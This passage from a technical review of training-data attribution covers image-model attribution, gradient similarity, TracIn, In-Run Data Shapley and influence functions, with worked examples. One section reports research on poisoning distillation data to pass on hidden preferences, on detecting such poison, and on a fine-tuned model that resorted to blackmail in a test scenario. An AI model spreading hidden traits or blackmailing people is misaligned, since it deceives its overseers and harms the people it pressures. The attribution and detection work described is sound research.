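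Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on seven image collections, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. The fit was fairly close when they measured differences in pixels (*R*² = 0.85) and looser when they used an embedding model to compare the images' content (*R*² = 0.59). The radius also shrank for people and artists. It still shrank when they divided the data into 96 parts and removed one whole part each time, which suggests that the decline isn't only due to a single source making up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

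Dai and Gifford then tested nearest-neighbour attribution. Suppose the search attributes a generated image to a particular painting. If they remove that painting from the training data and the model's new image is still closest to it, the painting was not needed for the resemblance. They compute the false attribution rate as *p*₁/*p*₂, where *p*₁ is how often the attribution stays the same after they remove the attributed source, and *p*₂ is how often it stays the same after they remove a different source at random. Dividing by *p*₂ corrects for attributions that change by chance. If *p*₁ is 0.6 and *p*₂ is 0.8, the false attribution rate is 75%.

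This rate rose with the size of the training set. In two longer series of ensembles, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, it rose with almost every increase in size. One image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, for example, was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the image substantially. With 50,000 artworks, the nearest neighbour of another image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all his work left the image largely unchanged.

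The test is strict because it counts an attribution as false even when the painting contributed to the image, if the painting was not the only thing keeping the two close together. The result also covers only leave-one-out effects, so it does not rule out tracing an image to a larger group of sources. Dai and Gifford suggest that the radius shrinks because a large training set contains the same features many times.

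The ensemble architecture is another reason for caution, because with codes like those above, removing one source also removes half the components. The change in the image partly reflects the loss of those components, so some of the shrinkage could mean only that components trained on more data agree with each other more. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, with and without each image, on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The radius shrank in these models too, but the results for larger sets rely on the ensembles.

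They also extrapolate from at most 162,770 training images to as many as a billion when they conclude that attribution to one source is "practically impossible" for current image generators. They acknowledge exceptions, since earlier research found that commercial-scale models produce near-copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million. A similarity search may well find the true source of such a copy.

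### Causes that the text does not show

In those experiments, the search found plausible sources that turned out not to matter. The search can also miss data that does matter if the text does not resemble the behaviour. This can happen in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's responses. The student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits even from responses that do not display them.

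In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used this effect to poison a dataset. The poisoned responses pass on a hidden preference, and the attack still worked after a different model paraphrased them all. An exact-text search would miss the paraphrased responses, and a search for statements of the preference would find little if the responses never state it.

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) test attribution methods using the poisoned dataset and a clean counterpart. They note that simple techniques, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when the documents obviously display the behaviour, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They propose GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying the hidden trait. The testbed is convenient because researchers know what the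 poison is and have clean data for comparison, but a developer investigating an ordinary model usually has neither advantage.

Similar effects occur without deliberate poisoning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini that was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, using responses from a different teacher model eliminated both behaviours, while dropping the prompts eliminated neither. Perhaps the rest of the data still carried the traits, and the new responses counteracted them. A developer who finds the right documents may therefore need to replace them rather than remove them, and a leave-one-out effect does not measure the effect of replacement.

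### Embeddings trained to predict influence

Similarity search might predict the effects of retraining better if the encoder learned from retraining results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, do this with a method called AirRep. They fine-tune a small language model on many random subsets of data and record each resulting model's loss on a set of validation examples. They then train GTE-Small, an ordinary text encoder with 30 million parameters, to predict which of two subsets gives the lower loss on a given example. They leave out pairs with nearly equal losses, since random variation between runs could have reversed their order.

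AirRep also changes how scores combine. Let *e_q* and *eᵢ* be the embeddings of the query and of training example *i*. The score of a subset is

Σᵢ αᵢ (*e_q* · *eᵢ*), with αᵢ = exp(|*e_q* · *eᵢ*|) / Σⱼ exp(|*e_q* · *eⱼ*|).

The weights αᵢ sum to 1, and examples with a strong positive or negative score get larger weights. If a subset consists of one document with a score of 0.8, adding an exact copy leaves the subset's score at 0.8, whereas an additive method would raise it to 1.6. Weighting handles duplicates better than adding scores does, but the weights depend only on the embeddings and cannot represent every kind of interaction between examples.

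Sun and colleagues compared the methods by LDS on four fine-tuning datasets that they had kept out of the encoder's training. The comparison includes LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses gradients, and TF-IDF, a word-overlap score related to BM25:

| Method | What it compares | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
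| RDS | The model's last-layer activations | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| GTE-Small | General text embeddings | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| LoGra | Compressed gradients | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| AirRep | Trained embeddings | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

Without the extra training, embeddings predicted almost nothing on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, SafeRLHF, whose responses are labelled safe or unsafe, general text embeddings matched LoGra. Using the model's own activations did not help, and TF-IDF did slightly better on average than either kind of embedding. AirRep scored highest on all four datasets, but its lead over LoGra was negligible on Tulu and small on FLAN. Even AirRep's average score of 0.262 leaves most of the ranking unexplained, although random variation between training runs may account for part of that.

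Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times faster than the gradient method and stores 384 numbers for each, compared with LoGra's 18,432. But preparing it takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters separately on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples, going through each subset twice. That took 20 million training passes, and testing every model on 10,000 validation examples added 100 million forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass and the examples are of similar length, the total is about the same as computing gradients for 50 million examples.

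For a single dataset of 1.7 million documents and a model of that size, computing the gradients directly would therefore take much less compute than using AirRep. AirRep makes more sense for a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, or when one encoder can serve many datasets. Sun and colleagues report that it generalises to new tasks and models. This is most useful for large models, whose gradients take more compute, but it depends on whether an encoder trained on a small model's fine-tuning runs can still predict how the large model responds to its data.

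## Comparing gradients

Gradient methods start from the effect of a single training step. Suppose the query is a loss. Let *gᵢ* be the gradient of training example *i*'s loss and *g_q* the gradient of the query, both at the model's current parameters θ. One step of gradient descent on example *i*, with learning rate η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − η*gᵢ*. If the step is small, the query changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that move:

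change in the query's loss ≈ *g_q* · (−η*gᵢ*) = −η (*gᵢ* · *g_q*).

The simplest gradient score is the dot product *gᵢ* · *g_q*. Training on example *i* lowers the query's loss if the score is positive and raises it if the score is negative.

In the linear model, with half the squared error as the loss, an example's gradient is −*r x*, where *r* is the model's error on it, so the score is *rᵢ r_q* (*xᵢ* · *x_q*). With a similarity of 0.9, η = 0.1 and an error of +1 on both examples, the formula gives a predicted fall of 0.09 in the query's loss. The actual fall is 0.086, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss.

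The score therefore includes the sign and size of the model's errors, which similarity search leaves out. It also depends on the model's parameters, so it can differ between two models trained on the same data.

A neural network's gradient has much the same structure. Take a layer that multiplies its input *a* by a matrix of weights. The backward pass computes δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and the gradient for the weights is the outer product of δ and *a*. For examples with a single input vector, the layer's share of the dot product is

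(*aᵢ* · *a_q*) (δᵢ · δ_q).

The left factor is the similarity between the model's activations on the two examples, which an embedding search can also measure. The right factor compares the errors backpropagated to the layer from each example. The full score is the sum of these products over all layers.

### Dot product and cosine

Examples that the model fits badly can dominate a ranking by dot product. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to an ordinary image's label and 0.01 to a mislabelled image's label. The output errors are then 0.01 and 0.99. If the last layer's activations all have the same length, a mislabelled image with a similarity of 0.1 to the query gets a score 11 times as large as an ordinary image with a similarity of 0.9.

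In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that misclassified training examples had strong influence scores for many test examples. They filtered these examples out before inspecting the results for text and ImageNet classifiers, because the same few examples did little to explain any particular prediction.

Cosine similarity avoids the problem by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. Only dividing by the training example's length affects the ranking, since the query's length is the same for every candidate. In the example above, the ordinary image would score 0.9 in the last layer and the mislabelled one 0.1 in absolute value. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw and unit-length gradients as separate representations of an example, and both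 are in use.

Cosine similarity discards the length of the gradient, even though a step on an example with a larger gradient moves the model further. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly can have the same cosine as one that changes the model a hundred times as much. Cosines also don't add up to a predicted change in loss, so they are better for finding a short list of documents to read than for predicting the effect of deleting a group of examples.

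### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced, scores a training example by adding up the effects of the training steps that used it. In the ideal form of the method, each step uses one example, and the influence of example *i* on the query is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps on *i*. The scores of all the training examples therefore add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the whole run. If the loss starts at 2.3 and ends at 0.3, the scores add up to exactly 2.0.

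This total describes how the actual run reduced the loss, not what would have happened in another run. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage over leave-one-out when the data contain near-copies. But TracIn can give every copy a positive score even though deleting one of them may change nothing.

The ideal sum is impractical because it requires measuring the query's loss before and after every step. TracIn replaces it with three approximations.

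TracIn estimates the change in loss at each training step with one dot product, as η (*gᵢ* · *g_q*). Real training uses batches, and this formula can split a batch's effect among its examples, which the ideal definition cannot do. In a batch of *b* examples, each gets its own dot product times η/*b*. This approximation seems to lose little accuracy. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

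**A few checkpoints.** The sum still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version uses *k* saved checkpoints and scores every example at each of them:

TracInCP(*i*, *q*) = η₁ (*gᵢ* · *g_q*)₁ + η₂ (*gᵢ* · *g_q*)₂ + … + ηₖ (*gᵢ* · *g_q*)ₖ.

Pruthi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 270 passes through the data, or 13,500 steps in batches of 1,000, and used nine checkpoints. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, but here it used each one 30 times. This multiplies every score by about the same number, so it barely changes the ranking, provided the gradients at the checkpoints are typical of the steps between them.

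Gradients at the end of training are often not typical of the whole run, because by then the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. A single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. The choice of checkpoint also changes which examples stand out. In a search for mislabelled images, using the 30th checkpoint put more deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while using the 150th put more trucks there. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly, but a developer who has only the final model can't use them.

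Computing gradients for only the last layer avoids most of the backward pass and most of the storage, but the score then omits the training example's effect on earlier layers. The score becomes the similarity between two examples' final-layer activations multiplied by the agreement between their output errors, so last-layer TracIn is close to an embedding search with a correction for the model's errors.

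Pruthi and colleagues tested that version by changing 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and ranking the images by self-influence. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions, which they also restricted to the last layer. This is good evidence that TracIn finds label errors, but not that it predicts the results of retraining.

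### Compute and storage

Scoring a training set at one checkpoint takes one forward and one backward pass per example, about the same computation as one epoch of training. The CIFAR-10 model trains for 270 epochs, so scoring at nine checkpoints would add about 3%, even with all the layers included. A language model, however, may train on most of its pre-training documents only once, in which case scoring them at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as the whole pre-training run.

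Storing the gradients is even harder. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so the gradients of 1.7 million fine-tuning documents would fill 27 petabytes per checkpoint. The alternative is to keep the query's gradient in memory, compute each training gradient, take the dot product of the two and discard the training gradient. This needs almost no storage, but every new batch of queries requires another pass through the training data.

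For some layers, *a* and δ take less space to store than their product. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution in language models, uses this exact form where it saves computation. Each token in a text has its own *a* and δ, so for a text of 128 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the factors contain about a million numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full gradient. At 2,048 tokens, the factors take as much space as the full gradient. Computing the dot product from the factors also requires comparing every token of one text with every token of the other, which becomes slow for long texts.

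*Traceprop* (2026) points out that the backward pass of ordinary training already produces what a per-example gradient requires, then discards it. Keeping compressed gradients during training avoids the separate pass through the data, and it records each gradient when the example changed the model. Developers must decide to do this before training starts.

### Dot products during training

If the queries are known before training, the gradients don't need to be stored. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents In-Run Data Shapley, which computes the dot products during training. At each step, it uses Shapley values to divide the change in the query's loss among the examples in the batch. To first order, this change is a sum of separate terms, one per example, so each example's Shapley value is its own term, −η (*gᵢ* · *g_q*). This is the step-by-step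 TracIn score with the opposite sign.

The name "In-Run Data Shapley" can mislead, because Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley averages over models retrained on subsets of the data, while the in-run version divides the loss change from a single training run among the training examples. The two can disagree, so a good in-run estimate does not show what retraining would do.

The method's real contribution is a faster way to compute the scores:

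1. Add the query to the training batch and run one backward pass on the sum of all the losses.
2. In each layer, collect *a* and δ for every example, which the pass produces anyway.
3. For each training example, multiply *aᵢ* · *a_q* by δᵢ · δ_q, and add up the results over the layers.
4. Use the same quantities to compute the ordinary gradient of the batch without the query, and update the model.

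In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, if *aᵢ* = (1, 2) and δᵢ = (3, 1), the training example's gradient is a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). If *a_q* = (2, 1) and δ_q = (1, −1), the query's gradient has rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8. The shortcut multiplies *aᵢ* · *a_q* = 4 by δᵢ · δ_q = 2, which also gives 8, without forming either matrix. In a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, it replaces 16.8 million multiplications with about 8,200 for each pair of tokens.

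On GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, Wang and colleagues report a running time "very close to that of regular training". Computing each gradient separately was more than 30 times slower. They also derive a second-order version, which takes about twice as long as ordinary training and subtracts an example's overlap with the rest of its batch. Copies of a document would then share the credit only if they were in the same batch.

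They also removed the roughly 16% of texts with negative scores from a sample of ten billion tokens and retrained GPT-2 on the rest. It reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This result supports using the scores to clean a dataset, where errors on single documents can average out.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the queries must exist before training. A company that wants to know which data helped on a fixed benchmark can meet this condition, but the developer who discovers a wrong cutoff date after release has to use saved checkpoints instead.

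### Effects that fade or grow

A dot product estimates how much the query's loss changes right after a step on the example. But retraining without the example measures the difference at the end of the run, after many further steps. Adding up dot products ignores that later training can erase or amplify each step's effect.

Whether an effect lasts depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose a step on example *i* shifts the parameters by a small amount along a direction with curvature *h*, and later steps use plain gradient descent. Each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − η*h*. With η = 0.1, the shift changes over the next 100 steps as follows:

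| Curvature *h* | Factor per step | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 99% |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 270% |

Two examples with equal dot products can therefore have very different effects on the finished model. Later training on the rest of the data almost completely reverses a parameter shift in a steep direction. A shift in a flat direction remains, and it grows where the curvature is negative. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first-order effect of removing an example from one step, which includes a factor for how much each later step shrinks or amplifies the shift. TracIn omits these factors.

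The same omission means that gradient similarity treats all directions as equally easy to change. If training keeps returning to an example, the parameters shift until the gradients from the other data balance the example's gradient. The shift is proportional to 1/*h*, where *h* is the curvature in that direction. The same gradient therefore moves the parameters 100 times as far where the curvature is 0.01 as where it is 1, but a dot product gives both directions the same weight.

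The effect of ignoring curvature depends on the model. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) compared TracIn with influence functions, which correct for curvature. In a linear regression with little noise in the training data, TracIn had an LDS of 0.815, only slightly below the influence function's 0.856. But the ten input features were independent and had equal variance, which is rare in real data. The curvature was therefore similar in every direction, so there was little to correct.

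For a small neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, TracIn had an LDS of 0.138, compared with 0.104 for influence functions and 0.112 for TRAK. Yang and colleagues' own method reached 0.164. They retrained 5,000 models, so the low scores are probably not due to too few subsets, although noise from the random seed may have lowered all four. TracIn's small lead over influence functions and TRAK shows that correcting for curvature does not guarantee a better result on a neural network. It is weak evidence for TracIn, since none of the four rankings was close to the true one.

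Gradient similarity did worse in a single-model test on a language model. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), dot products of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero over short stretches of training, while differentiating through the training steps reached 0.86 to 0.99 over the same stretches.

### Models trained with Adam

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average *m* of past gradients and another, *v*, of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to *m*/√*v*. Adam therefore takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, for parameters whose gradients are usually small.

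Dividing by √*v* can reverse a ranking. For example, a model might have two parameters, for which √*v* is 1 and 0.01, and the query's gradient might be (1, 1). If example A has the gradient (0.5, 0) and example B has (0, 0.02), their dot products with the query's gradient are 0.5 and 0.02, which puts A far ahead. Dividing the examples' gradients by √*v* first changes the dot products to 0.5 and 2, so B has four times the effect of A under Adam.

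LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues published in 2024 as a way to select fine-tuning data, corrects for this. It replaces the training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make after seeing that example, and keeps the query's ordinary gradient. As Liu and colleagues set it out, the update for example *i* is

Γᵢ = *m̂ᵢ* / (√*v̂ᵢ* + ε), with *mᵢ* = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*gᵢ* and *vᵢ* = β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*gᵢ*².

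The hats mark a correction for the averages' starting values, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Developers have to save Adam's running averages as well as the parameters at each checkpoint, because the calculation requires both.

The correction covers only the immediate step. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, a tenth of an example's gradient enters the average at once, and the rest acts through *m* over the following steps. LESS also leaves out how later training weakens or strengthens the example's effect.

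For data selection, correcting for Adam seems to help only a little. According to *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), models trained on data selected by LESS, which corrects for Adam, averaged 50.5 on benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for data selected with plain gradients and 46.0 for random data. Plain gradients thus gave about four-fifths of LESS's gain over random data. However, two selection methods can have equal benchmark averages while ranking individual documents quite differently.

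Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, measured the mismatch for individual examples. Their version of the in-run method for Adam runs at 95% of normal training speed and uses almost no extra memory. Within one run, its scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effect of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for scores based on plain gradient descent. Their headline correlation for plain scores, 0.11, is less informative because it compares scores from two runs, one with each optimizer. Those runs produced different models, so we would expect even perfect scores to disagree somewhat.

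The effect of a single step is also easier to predict than the effect of retraining. Deng, Hu and colleagues compared scores with the results of removing an example from one step and repeating the rest of the run. Their baseline follows an example's effect through the later steps as if training had used plain gradient descent. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, the baseline had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true effects. AdamW-influence, a version that follows AdamW's actual updates, reached 0.84. Assuming the wrong optimizer can therefore cause large errors even in a method that, unlike gradient similarity, accounts for later training.

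Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 30% of a sentiment dataset and retrained, which gave an accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 86.0% after removing a random 30%. The difference is about seven of the 872 test sentences.

A gradient match can also reflect the form of a text more than its subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that in language models the answer's format, such as multiple choice, affects gradient similarity more than the task's content, and that LESS tends to select examples in the query's format. These scores may still be correct, since training on a format can lower the loss on any question that uses it. But a developer looking for the source of a wrong cutoff date could get a list of short factual answers that have nothing to do with dates. Defining the query as the log-probability of the date alone may help, although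 the training examples' gradients would still depend partly on their format.

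## Influence functions and the cost of curvature

Influence functions account for the curvature that gradient similarity ignores by dividing each component of the gradient by the curvature in its direction. They come from robust statistics, where they describe how much one observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. They are hard to use on a large model because they require the inverse of the curvature matrix, which is too big to store. The available methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing this inverse directly.

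### From a zero gradient to a score

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the sum of the losses on all *n* examples. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so the examples' gradients cancel out:

*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *gₙ* = 0.

Now lower the weight of example *i* from 1 to 1 − ε. The minimum moves to new parameters θ(ε), where the weighted gradients again add up to zero:

Σⱼ *gⱼ*(θ(ε)) − ε *gᵢ*(θ(ε)) = 0.

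Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The Hessian H describes how the total gradient changes as the parameters move, so the sum changes at the rate H · dθ/dε. The second term contributes −*gᵢ*. This gives

H · dθ/dε = *gᵢ*, and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹*gᵢ*.

Removing the example means going all the way to ε = 1. If the parameters keep moving at the same rate, they shift by H⁻¹*gᵢ*, and the query's loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that shift:

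change in the query's loss on removing *i* ≈ *g_q*ᵀ H⁻¹ *gᵢ*.

A positive value means that the example helped, as with leave-one-out effects. But *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines influence as the effect of raising an example's weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Formulas based on the average loss instead of the sum also differ by a factor of *n*. Neither choice affects how well a method works, but a developer who overlooks the sign could delete helpful examples instead of harmful ones.

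The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is a single number *h*, the eigenvalue. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding *h*. When an example is removed, the gradients of the remaining examples no longer cancel, and the parameters move until they do. The parameters have to move further in directions with low curvature, because the gradient changes more slowly there.

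The derivation rests on five assumptions:

- The loss is twice differentiable, and training reached a point where its gradient is exactly zero.
- The curvature there is positive in every direction, so that H has an inverse.
- Retraining ends at the minimum that θ* turns into as the weight falls, and not at a different one.
- The parameters move in proportion to the change in weight, all the way from 1 to 0.
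- The query's loss changes in proportion to the movement of the parameters.

Linear regression satisfies the first three whenever the data determine a unique fit. Neural networks usually violate them, since developers often stop training before it converges and the loss can have many minima. The last two are approximations even in linear regression.

### Four training points

In a small example, a linear model has two parameters and no intercept, and the loss is half the squared error. Two training points have the input (2, 0), with targets *y* = 3 and *y* = 1. The other two have the input (0, 1), with targets 2 and 0. The best fit predicts the average target for each input, 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so the parameters are (1, 1). For this loss, the Hessian is the sum of the outer products of the inputs with themselves, a diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 2.

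The query is the input (1, 1) with target 3. The model predicts 2, so the loss is 0.5 and the query's gradient is (−1, −1). The first training point's gradient is (−2, 0) and the third's is (0, −1). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 2 and 1. Dividing these by the curvature in each direction, 8 and 2, gives influence estimates of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training point | Cosine of the inputs | Gradient dot product | Influence estimate | True change on removal |
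|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), *y* = 3 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| (2, 0), *y* = 1 | 0.71 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| (0, 1), *y* = 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1), *y* = 0 | 0.71 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cosine similarity between the inputs gives all four points the same score. The gradient dot product gets the signs right but ranks the first point above the third, because the first point's gradient is twice as long. But the curvature in that gradient's direction is four times as high, so removing the first point has less effect than removing the third. The influence estimates rank all four points correctly.

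The sizes of these estimates are wrong, though. The estimated effect of removing the third point is 0.5, but the actual effect is 1.5. Part of the gap exists because removing a point also removes its contribution to the curvature, while the formula keeps H fixed. In linear regression, dividing the estimate by one minus the point's leverage corrects for this exactly. The leverage, *xᵢ*ᵀ H⁻¹ *xᵢ*, measures how strongly the fit at a training point depends on that point's own target. All four leverages are 0.5, so the correction doubles the estimates for the first and third points to 0.5 and 1.0. Rescaled influence functions, which Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed in 2025, include a correction of this kind.

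The rest of the gap comes from the curvature of the query's own loss. Without the first point, the prediction falls by 0.5 and the query's error grows from 1 to 1.5. The loss rises by ½(1.5² − 1²) = 0.625, while a straight-line estimate gives 0.5. Without the third point, the error grows to 2 and the loss rises by 1.5, while the straight-line estimate gives 1.0.

The leverage is high because there are so few data points. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average here is 2/4. With 1,000 training points it would be 0.002, and the correction would hardly matter. A neural network can have far more parameters than training examples, so a large dataset alone doesn't guarantee a small correction.

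### A matrix too large to write down

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 98 exabytes at two bytes each. Zhu and Cangelosi estimate that forming such a matrix takes about *np²* operations and inverting it takes about *p³*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *p* is the number of parameters. For seven billion parameters, the inversion would take about 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations.

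Computing the score requires only the vector *s* = H⁻¹*g_q*, which has the same length as a gradient, and not the full inverse. Since H is symmetric, we can compute *s* once for each query and take its dot product with every training example's gradient. The remaining work is to solve H*s* = *g_q* for each query and to compute the gradients of all the candidate examples.

Solving the equation does not require forming H, because multiplying H by a vector is easy. The product H*v* is the rate at which the total gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*. In the four-point example, moving the parameters from (1, 1) to (2, 2) changes the total gradient from (0, 0) to (8, 2), which is H times (1, 1). Automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute gradients, also computes these Hessian-vector products exactly. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient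 over the same examples, but only needs memory for a few vectors of length *p*.

### Damping

A neural network's Hessian usually has many curvatures that are close to zero and some that are negative. Dividing by a curvature of 10⁻⁸ would make the entire score depend on one nearly flat direction, and dividing by a negative curvature would describe a move away from a peak instead of towards a minimum.

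To avoid this, most methods first replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. G's curvatures are never negative. For a linear model, G equals H, and for a network that fits every training example almost perfectly, the two are nearly the same. These methods then add a positive constant λ, the damping, to the diagonal of G, which means they divide each component of the gradient by *h* + λ instead of *h*.

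The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the four-point example, damping of 1 gives the first and third points scores of 2/9 ≈ 0.22 and 1/3 ≈ 0.33. Damping of 10 gives 2/18 ≈ 0.11 and 1/12 ≈ 0.08, which puts the first point ahead again. The order flips at λ = 4. As λ grows, the curvatures matter less and the ranking approaches that of plain gradient dot products. Damping also changes what the score estimates, because adding λ is equivalent to penalising the retrained model for moving away from its current parameters.

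### Solving the equation step by step

Conjugate gradient is a standard algorithm for equations of this form. It starts from a guess and moves along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that the move doesn't undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic, it needs at most one step per distinct curvature of the matrix, so at most two in the example. It assumes that curvature is positive. It also assumes that Hessian-vector products are consistent, so each step should go through the whole training set. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that it works poorly with products from random batches.

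LiSSA, the method Koh and Liang used, was designed to work with random batches. It relies on the matrix version of the geometric series 1/*a* = 1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + …, and amounts to repeating one update:

*s* ← *s* − α((G + λI)*s* − *g_q*).

Here α is a step size, I is the identity matrix, and each update estimates G from a fresh batch. The update stops changing *s* once (G + λI)*s* equals *g_q*. To converge, α must be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in flat directions slow. In the four-point example, with α = 0.1, no damping and a starting guess of zero, the scores develop like this:

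| Updates | First point (exact value 0.25) | Third point (exact value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.336 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.494 |

After one update, the scores are the gradient dot products times 0.1, and their order is wrong. The order becomes correct only at the fourth update. Curvatures of 8 and 2 are close together for a neural network. With the same step size, the component along a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would be only a tenth of the way to its final value after 1,000 updates.

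Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after *J* updates has roughly the same effect as extra damping of 1/(α*J*). A developer who stops early therefore applies more damping than intended, perhaps without knowing it. LiSSA can also take thousands of updates, must restart for every query, and is sensitive to its step size. These problems may explain why it has done worse than plain gradient dot products in some published comparisons, even though the formula it approximates contains more information.

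The Arnoldi method does the iterative work once per model instead of once per query. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by H and keeps only the part of each result that is perpendicular to the earlier ones. These vectors give good approximations to the directions with the largest curvatures. The method then reduces each gradient to its components along these directions, and dividing by the curvature is trivial. In 2022, Schioppa and colleagues used this method to apply influence functions to vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Storing 100 of the collected vectors for a seven-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 terabytes of memory at two bytes per number.

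Arnoldi's central assumption is that the discarded directions don't matter. In the four-point example, keeping only the steeper direction would leave the first point's score at 0.25 but give the third point, the most influential, a score of zero.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Another approach replaces the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert. K-FAC does this one layer at a time. Each weight's gradient is the product of one activation *a* and one error δ, so each entry of the layer's Gauss-Newton matrix is the average, over the training data, of a product of two activations and two errors. K-FAC replaces this with the average product of the two activations times the average product of the two errors. It therefore needs only a matrix A of averages for pairs of activations and a matrix S of averages for pairs of errors.

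A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, so its full block of the curvature matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC's factors, A and S, have 16.8 million entries each. Inverting both takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, compared with 5 × 10²¹ for the full block. To apply the inverse, K-FAC arranges the layer's gradient as a matrix and multiplies it by S⁻¹ on one side and A⁻¹ on the other.

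K-FAC makes two assumptions on top of the Gauss-Newton approximation. It treats layers separately, as if changing one layer's weights had no effect on another layer's gradients. It also assumes that activations and errors are statistically independent. Suppose a weight's input *a* is 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and the error δ is 1 when the input is 2 and 0 otherwise. The true average of *a*²δ² is 2. K-FAC multiplies the average of *a*², which is 2, by the average of δ², which is 0.5, and gets 1. Its curvature estimate is therefore half the true value, which doubles the influence score if there is no damping.

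EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but measures the curvature along them instead of multiplying averages. For one query, the whole procedure is:

1. Run a sample of training data through the model and average the products of activations and of errors to get A and S for each layer. The errors come from labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions, because this is what makes the result an estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix.
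2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S.
3. Go through the sample again and record the average squared gradient along each pair of eigenvectors. These are the corrected eigenvalues, 16.8 million of them for the layer above.
4. Express the query's gradient in terms of the eigenvectors, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and convert the result back.
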